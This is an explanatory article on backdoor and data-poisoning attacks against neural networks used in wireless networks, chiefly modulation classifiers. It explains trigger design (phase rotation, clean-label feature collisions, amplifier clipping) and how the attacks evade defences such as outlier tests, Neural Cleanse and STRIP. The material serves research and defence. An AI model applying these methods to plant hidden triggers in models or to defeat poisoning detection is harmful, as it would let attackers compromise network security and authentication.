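# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning models in communications networks

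## How a backdoor works, and what learned models do in a network

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. It stays inactive on ordinary inputs and activates when an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose beforehand. The model then produces the target behaviour, such as a false label or a wrong control command. Some researchers call backdoors "Trojans".

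Researchers have trained models for communications networks to identify the type of a radio signal, tell one transmitter from another, divide mobile capacity among users and detect hostile traffic. Many of the inputs to these models come from outside. Anyone with a transmitter can add something to a radio channel, and anyone with a connection can send packets, so an attacker can often present a trigger easily. Planting the backdoor is harder because the attacker needs some influence over the training. For that reason, the US standards agency NIST (2025) considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world.

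### Two losses, one model

A model of the usual kind learns from examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels. A backdoor attack brings in a second set of examples, which carry the trigger and pair it with the target behaviour. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models*, write the combined objective as a sum, which in slightly simpler notation is:

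$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poisoned}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\tau),\,t\big)$$

Here *f* is the model with parameters θ, ℓ is the loss on one example, τ is the trigger, ⊕ is the operation that puts the trigger into an input, and *t* is the target behaviour. The first sum is small when the model answers clean examples correctly, and the second is small when it shows the target behaviour on triggered examples. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the first sum by a weight α between 0 and 1 and the second by 1 − α. An attacker whose priority is to stay hidden picks an α near 1.

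An attacker can plant a backdoor without writing this formula into the victim's software. If the training data contain triggered examples with the target label, an ordinary training program that minimises its total loss will minimise both sums. Changing or adding training examples to plant a backdoor is called data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly, or changes the updates that someone else will merge into them.

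The two sums do not conflict as long as the model can tell a triggered input from a clean one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) illustrate how it might do so with two networks side by side. One does the job, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer passes on the attacker's output whenever the second network detects the trigger. A customer who orders a model usually fixes its architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network. Gu and colleagues therefore investigated whether a standard network could do both tasks with the parameters it already has.

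A model can often learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on genuine inputs, and Manoj and Blum (2021) explain why in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Here is a simplified version of their linear case. Suppose three numbers describe each input, and the third is zero in every genuine input. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total determines the label. Clean examples don't constrain the third weight, because they always multiply it by zero. If an attacker adds training examples with a 1 in third place and the target label, training drives the third weight to a large value. The classifier then treats genuine inputs as before, but assigns almost any input with a 1 in third place to the target class.

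Manoj and Blum measure this spare room by what they call memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which models of a given family can attach arbitrary labels while still labelling genuine inputs correctly. If that number is above zero for the inputs that the available triggers can produce, a backdoor attack exists. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates this theorem and adds that a capacity of *k* permits *k* backdoors with different triggers at once, while a capacity of zero permits none.

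Adding clean training data may not stop a backdoor attack. In the settings that Manoj and Blum analysed, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the model family and the success rate sought, but not on the amount of clean data. The attack can therefore still work as the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero, provided the number of poisoned examples stays high enough. Manoj and Blum also proved that when inputs have far more dimensions than the genuine data use, a random pattern will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker may need to know very little about the data.

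The proofs assume two classes, a model that can label every genuine example correctly, and a learner that simply minimises its training errors. The second assumption fails for radio data in heavy noise, where no model can label every example correctly. The theory explains why models commonly have room for a backdoor, but only experiments can determine how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor a particular neural network.

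### BadNets

NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) traces an earlier neural-network backdoor to 2013 but agrees that the field began to grow rapidly in 2017, with *BadNets* and two other papers.

The first test used a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every genuine image. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. On triggered images, the network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time. In a variant that shifted every triggered digit up by one, they found filters in the network's first layer that seemed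 to respond to the trigger alone, so training had formed the thought experiment's second network from parts of the existing one.

The attack also worked on traffic signs, a harder case. With a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell further on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in the version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer might have noticed this drop by comparing accuracy class by class with an honestly trained network, but a buyer who had outsourced the training would not have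 had one.

Gu and colleagues also adapted a backdoored network for US signs to Swedish ones by retraining its final layers from scratch on clean images. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from one without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. When the researchers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20 before the adaptation, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

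### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers judge a model on a test set, examples held back from training. If every example is clean, the score depends only on the first sum in the objective, whatever the value of the second. This is the general reason a backdoor stays dormant during testing, and adding more clean examples does not help reveal it.

An illustrative example, with made-up numbers, shows how researchers measure the two halves separately. A classifier sorts radio signals into four modulation schemes, A to D, a modulation scheme being the method by which a transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave. There are 10,000 training signals. An attacker adds a trigger to 100 of them, all from schemes B, C and D, and relabels them as A. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. (Papers differ a little here. Wan and colleagues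 divide by the number of benign examples, which would give 100 / 9,900. At high rates the gap becomes large.) After training, the test results are:

| True scheme | Clean signals tested | Labelled correctly | Triggered signals tested | Labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 470 | – | – |
| B | 500 | 455 | 500 | 480 |
| C | 500 | 460 | 500 | 465 |
| D | 500 | 455 | 500 | 480 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,840 | 1,500 | 1,425 |

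Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 1,840 / 2,000 = 92%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, is 1,425 / 1,500 = 95%. The second calculation excludes signals of scheme A because the model should label them A even without the trigger, so counting them would inflate the success rate.

If an honestly trained model gets 1,846 clean signals right, six more than the backdoored model, the difference is smaller than the variation of about twelve expected from drawing a different 2,000 test signals. A few stray triggered signals in the test set would not reveal the backdoor either. Twenty of them, correctly labelled and all misclassified, would lower the measured accuracy from 92% to about 91%. If the developer had split the test set off from the same poisoned collection, even that drop would disappear,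 because those signals would carry the attacker's labels and the model's answers would count as correct.

A success rate also needs a baseline, which is how often a model without the backdoor labels the same triggered signals as A. If the baseline is 3%, the backdoor accounts for roughly 92 of the 95 percentage points. If it is 60%, the trigger mostly works by distorting signals so that they look like A. The Swedish test included this kind of control.

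### Evasion and sabotage

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a model trained without tampering and alters an input until the model gets it wrong. The alteration depends on the model and usually on the individual input, as Gao and colleagues explain, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be almost any pattern the attacker chooses, and one trigger can work on every input. Universal perturbations are more like triggers, because a single pattern fools a clean model on many inputs. But the attacker still has to find a pattern to which the model happens to be vulnerable, and the success rate is usually well below a backdoor's. Retraining from scratch on trustworthy data removes a backdoor but not the weakness to evasion.

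Poisoning can also aim to degrade a model's overall performance, which NIST calls availability poisoning. NIST gives the example of spammers who filled their messages with words from legitimate mail, so that filters learned to block legitimate mail too. The usual performance measures tend to reveal these attacks because the model gets worse overall. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, wants accuracy on clean inputs to stay high.

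According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use. A defender can therefore intervene at either point, but in a radio network the data received in use is hard to guard because the receiver has to listen to an open channel.

### How the backdoor gets in

Gu and colleagues considered attacks by a firm that trains a model for a customer and by someone who posts a model online for others to download. Later work added more routes of attack, and the attacker's power varies greatly between routes.

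The weakest attacker can alter only the data. Developers who record radio signals or network traffic in the field also record whatever an attacker sends while they are listening, and those who download a public dataset depend on everyone who contributed to it. In the basic version that Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker can alter part of the data but doesn't know the model's structure or parameters. Attackers who cannot set the labels either can use clean-label attacks, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels. The real-world poisonings that NIST lists all affected systems that kept learning from data strangers sent them. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. As NIST describes them, none of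 the three involved a trigger.

When training is outsourced, a malicious trainer controls the data, the training procedure and the final parameters. Gao and colleagues consider this the easiest way to insert a backdoor, with attack success rates often close to 100%. They add that the trainer can include a loss term that penalises whatever signs a known defence looks for. A defence that works well against attackers who can only poison data may therefore not work against a dishonest supplier.

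A user may download a model that somebody else pretrained on broad data and adapt it to a new task. An attacker who backdoors such a model controls the original training but not the adaptation, and may not know which classes the new task has. This makes it difficult to steer the adapted model to a specific wrong answer, but the trigger can still reduce its accuracy, as it did with the Swedish signs.

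An attacker can also insert a backdoor through shared updates. In federated learning, many devices train one model by sending a server updates computed on their own data. A compromised device can send a poisoned update, and the server never receives the data used to compute it. Gao and colleagues list two further routes that are less specific to machine learning: malicious code in the software libraries used for training, and physical or memory faults that flip bits in a deployed model's stored parameters.

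### Radio signals as numbers

Many of the models in a network take radio signals as input. A transmitter sends a wave at a carrier frequency and encodes information by varying the wave, most often its amplitude (the height of the wave) and phase (the point it has reached in its cycle). A receiver can record both as a pair of numbers called an I/Q sample. I, for "in-phase", is the amount of a cosine wave in the signal, and Q, for "quadrature", is the amount of a sine wave, which runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cosine.

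The amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and the phase is the angle whose tangent is Q/I. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online radio textbook, works through the pair I = 0.7, Q = −0.4, which has an amplitude of 0.806 and a phase of −29.7 degrees. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz records two million pairs per second.

Each sample can be plotted as a point, with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical, and many modulation schemes use an agreed set of points. With four points, each can stand for two bits. A neural network receives the samples as two rows of numbers, much as an image classifier receives pixels, and a trigger is a change to those numbers. For instance, rotating the point in the textbook example by 10 degrees gives I = 0.76 and Q = −0.27 without changing the amplitude or the signal's power.

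Every receiver picks up noise, which shifts the received points away from where the transmitter put them. PySDR defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the signal power divided by the noise power. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), which TU Delft's *Noise performance characterization* gives as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power, at 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −8 dB the noise has about six times the power of the signal.

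A backdoor's success rate is hard to interpret without its signal-to-noise ratio, because noise lowers clean accuracy whether or not a backdoor is present and can also blur a trigger. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, simulated 10,000 transmitted symbols (short blocks of signal) at ratios from −8 to 18 dB. At 8 dB, where the signal has about 6.3 times the power of the noise, they reached an attack success rate of about 95% with a poisoning rate of 5%.

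### Where learned models sit in a network

Researchers have attacked models in five parts of a network, from the antenna to the control room. The table describes what these models do and does not imply that operators run them today.

| Place | What the model takes in | What it puts out | A possible target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signal | I/Q samples or other channel measurements | The modulation scheme, the antenna beam to use, or the meaning of a message | The receiver decodes a signal with the wrong scheme |
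| Device authentication | I/Q samples that bear traces of a transmitter's hardware | The identity of the device | An impostor passes as a known device |
| Radio resource control | Key performance indicators (KPIs), such as throughput and number of users | The share of capacity for each group of users | One group loses capacity |
| Traffic monitoring | Features of packets and connections | A verdict of normal or hostile | Hostile traffic counts as normal |
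| Operations | Text such as instructions, logs and manuals | Diagnoses and configuration settings | The network receives a faulty setting |

Among the functions that learned models perform on the radio signal, modulation classification is the best studied. Salmi and Bogucka note that a backdoored classifier would make a receiver misread legitimate signals and so interrupt communication. A newer function is semantic communication, in which the system aims to preserve a message's meaning or its usefulness for a task, beyond recovering its bits. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied two transmitters that share a channel to one receiver, with an adversary who sends a weak trigger over the air during training.

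Device authentication relies on small hardware differences between transmitters, which leave a fingerprint in the signal. Salmi and Bogucka cite a neural network that identifies one device among otherwise identical ones. Such a model is a security control, so a single misclassification can admit an intruder.

One level up, models allocate radio resources, which Wan and colleagues mention as a way to make wireless networks more efficient. Much of the security research on this use concerns Open RAN, a design for mobile radio access networks in which parts from different vendors connect through open interfaces. Its control applications, called xApps, read KPIs and adjust the network in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An attacker outside the network cannot write a KPI directly and has to influence what the network measures, so a trigger in the KPIs is harder to deliver than one in a radio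 waveform.

Intrusion detection has the longest history of poisoning attacks of any application in the table. The first known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted a system that generated computer worm signatures from network traffic. Language models for operations are the most recent application. Yang and colleagues expect them to become essential to future networks, and warn that the cost of training them pushes developers towards third-party datasets, rented computing platforms and downloaded models, any of which can introduce a backdoor.

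## Modulation classifiers triggered by changes to the radio signal

A modulation classifier identifies the modulation scheme used in a short stretch of received signal. A receiver needs the scheme to recover the bits, but the scheme isn't always known in advance. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) mentions spectrum regulators and radios that share frequencies with other users, both of which need to identify active transmitters nearby. Armed forces classify unknown signals before jamming them or deceiving their receivers (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023, *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*). In Open RAN, xApps can classify signals, for example to detect a band's incumbent users (*Task-Oriented Communications for NextG*, 2022).

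Digital schemes differ in the set of I/Q points they use. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) has two points on opposite sides of the origin, QPSK has four points a quarter turn apart, and 8PSK has eight points spaced evenly around a circle. 16QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) has sixteen points in a four-by-four grid, so its amplitude varies as well as its phase. Older classifiers compared statistics that experts chose, whereas a neural network learns features from the I/Q samples.

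Much of the research below tests attacks on simulated signals from one public dataset, RadioML2016.10a. O'Shea and West made it by sending the works of Shakespeare and a podcast episode through software modulators, then through a simulated channel with clock drift, fading and noise. The dataset has 220,000 signals of 128 I/Q samples each, in 11 modulation schemes and at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. DeepSig, which distributes it, now keeps it for historical and educational use and advises researchers to record real signals for new work.

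### A rotated signal as the trigger

Salmi and Bogucka credit Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019) with the first backdoor attack on radio communications. In the paper's scenario, a receiver authenticates signals by their modulation scheme and accepts only one scheme. The attacker wants to transmit in a different scheme and still be accepted.

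The attacker can alter the training data but doesn't know the model. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu suggest that the attacker could gain access while the data is being collected, through an infected model that the developer uses as a starting point, or during the manufacture of the hardware that runs the classifier. Altering the training data would be harder for someone with only a transmitter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) stress that an over-the-air attacker cannot directly edit a classifier's training data and can only influence what the receiver records.

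The trigger is a rotation. The attacker picks some training signals, turns every I/Q point in them by the same angle θ, and changes their labels to the target scheme. The rotation matrix is:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I' \\ Q' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} I \\ Q \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating the 16QAM point I = 3, Q = 1 by an illustrative 20 degrees (cosine 0.940, sine 0.342) gives I′ = 3 × 0.940 + 1 × 0.342 = 3.16 and Q′ = −3 × 0.342 + 1 × 0.940 = −0.09. This matrix turns the point clockwise, so its phase moves from 18.4 to −1.6 degrees, while its amplitude stays at √10 = 3.16. Because no amplitude changes, checking the signal's power can't reveal the rotation. Nor can checking the ratio of its peak power to its average power, which other researchers had proposed to detect evasion attacks. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu considered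 a wide range of angles and report that a small one is enough, but they give no figure.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker applies the same rotation to an ordinary signal in the forbidden scheme and transmits it. This requires no special equipment or signal-specific computation.

The main experiment used two of the 11 schemes. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu poisoned the training data by rotating 16QAM signals and labelling them as 8PSK. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input, on 80% of the data, tested it on the remaining 20% and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. With 100 poisoned signals, the attack success rate exceeded 90% at every signal-to-noise ratio they report. Even with 400 poisoned signals, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of a network trained without poisoned signals.

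The paper describes the 100 signals as 10% of all samples. The dataset has 1,000 signals per scheme at each noise level, so the 100 signals are apparently 10% of the 16QAM signals at one level, or 5% of the two classes together. Either way, the attacker has to control a substantial part of the data.

The attack success rate is harder to interpret at the noisiest levels. Suppose the noise is so strong that a network labels every signal as 8PSK. Its accuracy on untriggered signals from two equally common classes is 50%, the same as guessing, and a network without a backdoor would do no better. The attack success rate on triggered 16QAM signals is 100%, even though the trigger has had no effect. Relabelling 16QAM training signals as 8PSK makes a network more likely to behave this way because 8PSK becomes the more common label. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report no baseline from a network without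 a backdoor, which would show whether this is happening. Their evidence is strongest when the noise is mild, because the network then also classifies untriggered 16QAM signals correctly.

### What an unknown phase does to the trigger

A receiver can rarely determine the absolute phase of an incoming signal, because its oscillator isn't synchronized with the transmitter's and the phase also depends on the path the wave has taken. O'Shea and West list random carrier phase among the effects present in virtually every real radio link. This random phase is a problem for an attacker whose trigger is a change of phase.

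Suppose a clean signal arrives from the channel rotated by an angle φ, and a triggered one by φ − θ. If φ is equally likely to be any angle, then so is φ − θ, and triggered and clean signals have exactly the same statistics. No classifier can tell them apart, however the attacker has poisoned it. The attack success rate then equals the rate at which the classifier mistakes clean 16QAM signals for 8PSK.

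A phase-rotation trigger can work only if the phases of clean signals cluster around certain values. That might happen when the receiver corrects the phase using a known opening sequence and the attacker rotates only the signal after that sequence. A smaller restriction is that a 90-degree rotation cannot serve as a trigger for 16QAM, because it leaves the grid of signal points unchanged.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu do not describe a test with an unknown receiver phase. They write the received signal as *Hx* + *n*, where *H* is the channel and *n* the noise, and state that the attacker doesn't need to know *H*. They claim that the attack succeeds over different channel conditions, based on results at different signal-to-noise ratios. The results imply that the phases in their data were not spread evenly around the circle, because otherwise the network could not have classified clean 16QAM signals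 correctly while labelling rotated ones as 8PSK. The simulated channel includes frequency drift and some phase noise, so the trigger evidently tolerates some variation, but how much is unknown.

A trigger that rotates the signal's phase would be less effective against some classifiers. *A Learnable Distortion Correction Module for Modulation Recognition* (2018) describes a small network that estimates a signal's phase and frequency offsets and undoes them before classification. If its estimates are accurate, it should undo the attacker's rotation along with the channel's. However, it learns from the modulation labels alone, so false labels could distort its training too. In *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments*, Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux (2020) instead trained a classifier on randomly shifted phases so that it would ignore them. Both designs address the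 ordinary difficulty of receiving signals whose phase is unknown and were not meant as defences, so a developer might adopt one without thinking about backdoors.

### Defences against the rotation

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tested random rotation as a defence. When they rotated only the training signals by random angles, clean accuracy at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%. It fell to 37% when the receiver also rotated each incoming signal at random. Guessing between two classes would score 50%, so they probably used more than two modulation schemes in this test. They concluded that random rotation doesn't work against the attack.

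That conclusion is based on clean accuracy. The paper doesn't report how the defence affected the attack success rate, and by the argument above, random rotations over the full circle should disable the trigger completely. The results show that the defence reduced clean accuracy too much for the network tested.

This loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. In *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2019) rotated signals from the same dataset by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in both training and testing. In testing, they summed the network's predictions for the four copies. Accuracy rose by about 8% between −6 and −2 dB and by about 2% from 4 dB upwards, although their network was of a different kind and received amplitudes and phases instead of raw I/Q values. Their rotations would not stop the attack, because a 20-degree trigger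 is still distinguishable when clean signals are rotated only by multiples of 90 degrees. A defender needs rotations through arbitrary angles, as in the work of Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux, but none of these studies measured how often a backdoor attack succeeds against a classifier that handles such rotations well.

Researchers differ on how far they can safely rotate training signals. Rotating every symbol in a QPSK signal by one quadrant leaves it a QPSK signal, because the modulation scheme is a property of the whole pattern of symbols. This is why a classifier can ignore phase offsets. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition*, keep their transformations small because they think large ones can push a signal into another class, such as when a QPSK symbol is rotated into the next quadrant.

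The other two defences look for poisoned examples after training. Both examine the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the 64 numbers this network computes for each signal just before it produces a label. They use these activations because the network may give a rotated 16QAM signal and a genuine 8PSK signal the same label for different reasons, and the activations may show the difference.

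One method finds statistical outliers by measuring each value's distance from the median of the set. The median of those distances is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. A value's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. For the made-up values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3, the distances are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 6, and the MAD is 1. The value 9 has an index of 6 / 1.4826 = 4.0, and the value 4 has an index of 0.7. If the values are normally distributed, an index above 2 marks an outlier with more than 95% probability. Because the method uses medians, a few extreme values have little effect on it.

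Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied this test at 10 dB with 48 and with 480 poisoned signals per label, which they report as 6% and 60% of the data. The poisoned signals stood out more as their number grew, and with 48 the difference between clean and poisoned signals was not statistically significant. This is a problem for defenders, because a careful attacker poisons as few signals as possible.

The other method groups the activations. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu compressed them with t-SNE, which reduces each long list of numbers to two or three while keeping neighbours close together as far as possible. With 80 poisoned signals, the clean and poisoned signals formed visibly separate clusters. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points, then separated them with over 98% accuracy.

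However, a support vector machine learns that boundary from examples already labelled clean or poisoned, and a defender who had those labels would not need to look for the poison. The 98% score therefore measures how separable the two groups are, and is little guide to how well a defender could find the poisoned signals without labels. The score also depends on the share of poisoned signals in the test. If the 80 poisoned signals made up a tenth of it, labelling every signal clean would score 90%.

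A simpler check might work better than either method, at least against rotation. Huang, Liu and Wang argue that traditional higher-order statistics, such as averages of a signal's fourth powers, can expose the rotated signals because rotation leaves these statistics unchanged. One such statistic is the average of the fourth power of the amplitude, divided by the square of the average power. This ratio is 1 for 8PSK, where every point has the same amplitude, and 132 / 10² = 1.32 for 16QAM, whatever the rotation. A signal labelled 8PSK with a ratio near 1.32 probably has the wrong label. Noise and filtering shift these values, so the check is less reliable on poor signals, but it requires no trained network.

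### Poisoned signals with correct labels

Huang, Liu and Wang designed a clean-label attack to pass that check. Clean-label attacks are harder to build than those with false labels. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger* that a correctly labelled signal already contains features that account for its label, so a network can learn those and ignore the trigger. With a false label, the trigger is the only thing in the signal that predicts that label.

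Huang, Liu and Wang avoid the difficulty by leaving the trigger out of the poisoned signals. In their example the attacker wants the classifier to label 8PSK signals as BPSK when the trigger is present. The trigger is a random sequence, 40 samples long in the main tests, at a random position within the 128. The attacker adds it to an 8PSK signal and records the features that a trained network computes from the result. Next, the attacker takes a genuine BPSK signal and searches for a tiny change *p* that gives it nearly the same features:

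$$\min_{p}\ \big\|\,f_\theta(y_{\text{8PSK}}+t)\;-\;f_\theta(y_{\text{BPSK}}+p)\,\big\|^2 \quad\text{with every element of } p \text{ at most } \delta$$

Here *t* is the trigger and *f* gives the network's internal features. The altered BPSK signal goes into the training data with its correct label, BPSK. The network learns to label signals with those features as BPSK. When an 8PSK signal with the trigger arrives later, it produces the same features, so the network labels it BPSK.

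The limit δ was 0.0001. O'Shea and West scaled each signal so that the energies of its 128 samples add up to 1, which makes a typical amplitude about 0.09. A change of δ is therefore roughly a thousandth of the signal's amplitude. On a plot of I/Q points, the altered signal looks like any other BPSK signal. Classifying it by higher-order statistics also gives BPSK, and a person who checks the labels by hand finds them correct.

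For each noise level, Huang, Liu and Wang trained on 250 clean 8PSK signals, 150 clean BPSK signals and 100 poisoned signals, so poisoned signals made up 20% of the training set and 40% of the target class. They tested with 200 triggered signals. With a trigger length of 40, the attack almost always succeeded at every noise level, and the network made few errors on clean signals above −5 dB. Shorter triggers succeeded less often.

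To achieve this stealth, the attacker must know more about the victim's model. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's attacker can poison data without seeing the model, but the search for *p* requires a network whose features resemble the victim's. Huang, Liu and Wang assume that the receiver fine-tunes a pretrained model, and they compute the poison on the same architecture. They don't state the strength of the trigger, which covers nearly a third of the signal, and they report no baseline from a clean network, so interference from the trigger may account for some of the errors.

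Tang and colleagues assume an attacker with even more control, a dishonest training service that optimises the trigger and the model together and penalises visible differences between triggered and clean signals. Attack success rates exceeded 99.2%, with or without false labels, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.6%. However, they also assume that malware on the receiver adds the trigger after the signal arrives, and an attacker with that much access could perhaps change the classifier's output directly. Tang and colleagues maintain that existing outlier detection can easily find the older rotation trigger because rotated points lie far from normal ones. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's own outlier test suggests otherwise when little of the training data is poisoned, although they examined activations rather than the signals themselves.

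Huang, Liu and Wang proposed defending against their own attack with a form of activation clustering that needs no list of known poisoned signals. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the last hidden layer's activations for all signals with a given label. The defender then compresses the activations with independent component analysis and uses the k-means algorithm to sort them into two groups. If the two groups are clearly distinct, something is probably wrong with the data for that modulation scheme.

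At 18 dB, the signals labelled 8PSK formed a single group, while those labelled BPSK split into two, so the method revealed the poisoning that the I/Q plot and the statistics had not. This split is expected because the trigger would have no effect unless the poisoned signals differed from genuine BPSK in the network's features. Averaged over 20 runs, detection improved with longer triggers, and Huang, Liu and Wang consider it reliable above about 25 samples, the lengths an attacker would need.

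The k-means defence was tested on a favourable case, in which 40% of the suspect class was poisoned and the second group was large. K-means always returns the number of groups it is set to find, so the defender also needs a rule to decide whether a split is real. This is harder when only a few signals are poisoned.

### A trigger from the power amplifier

All these attackers edit signals that a receiver has already recorded. Salmi and Bogucka consider this impractical where an organisation guards its data well, and moved the manipulation to the transmitter. Their trigger exploits a weakness of the power amplifier, the component that strengthens a signal before it reaches the antenna. An amplifier reproduces a signal accurately only up to an amplitude *A*. In their model, it reduces any amplitude above *A* to *A* and leaves the phase unchanged.

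The signals in this study use OFDM, a method that spreads data over many narrow frequencies at once. Their sum occasionally has high peaks, so the amplifier normally clips some samples at a threshold, *A*. The attacker finds samples less than 0.1*A* below the threshold and raises them slightly above it. If *A* is 1, the attacker raises a sample with amplitude 0.95 to just over 1 and the amplifier clips it to 1, while a sample at 0.80 stays as it was. The trigger is the difference between this output and the normal one, here 0.05. Clipping spreads the distortion across the frequencies, where it resembles the distortion that amplifiers cause anyway. The simulated receiver included a stage meant to cancel clipping noise, but the attack still worked.

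The attacker also relabels the altered samples as the target scheme. Salmi and Bogucka don't explain how an attacker who cannot access the stored dataset would change its labels. An attacker who controls the transmitter might misreport the scheme in use, but that is a further assumption.

The simulations covered 11 modulation schemes and poisoning rates from 5% to 45%. They compared the amplifier attack with Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's rotation attack and with a third attack, which adds two random vectors to the I and Q values. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, the amplifier attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% poisoning. The rotation attack needed 12% poisoning to match that, and the random-vector attack needed 15%. With all three at 5% poisoning, the amplifier attack's success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, while at low signal-to-noise ratios the rotation attack's fell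 below 80% and the random-vector attack's below 70%. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of that of a network trained on unpoisoned data.

The lead over the rotation attack at low signal-to-noise ratios is consistent with the doubts about the 2019 figures. Those figures were over 90% at every noise level, but they came from a test with twice the stated poisoning rate and only two schemes to choose from. Salmi and Bogucka's formula for the received signal includes a phase offset for each symbol, but they don't state its values, so their rerun of the rotation attack doesn't settle the question of unknown phase either.

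Activation is the weakest part of the amplifier attack. The attacker cannot send someone else's signal through a chosen amplifier, so they probe the amplifier, train a neural network to imitate it, use that network to estimate the trigger, and transmit the estimate at the same time as the legitimate signal. The two waves add at the receiver, but they can reproduce the trigger only if they arrive in phase. Adding a wave of amplitude 0.05 to a sample of 0.95 gives 1.00 if they are in phase, but 0.90 if they are half a cycle apart, which changes the signal in the wrong direction.

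In their simulation, Salmi and Bogucka add the estimated trigger directly to the test signal, without modelling a separate channel between attacker and receiver. They justify this by citing Davaslioglu and Sagduyu for the claim that fading does not affect triggers. That study varied the noise level and used a rotation, which travels with the signal itself, so it offers little evidence that fading would not affect a trigger sent separately. Huang, Liu and Wang similarly assume that the channel leaves their trigger unchanged. Adesina and colleagues disagree, arguing that a channel weakens an attacker's signal and shifts its phase, and that an attacker who ignores this may fail. Later work on semantic communication sends triggers through a modelled channel.

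Salmi and Bogucka tested three defences, and all failed. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger that would move every signal into one class, gave all 11 schemes anomaly indices between 0.92 and 1.13, well below the alarm level of 2. Salmi and Bogucka attribute this failure to the search method, which assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern added to each input, whereas clipping alters each signal differently.

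With STRIP, the defender disturbs a single input in many random ways and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when they agree. Predictions should vary for a clean input, but a strong trigger should keep forcing the same label. Average entropy was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, so STRIP could not separate them. This also hints at a weakness in the attack, because if random disturbances stop the trigger from forcing its label, interference from other transmitters might do so too.

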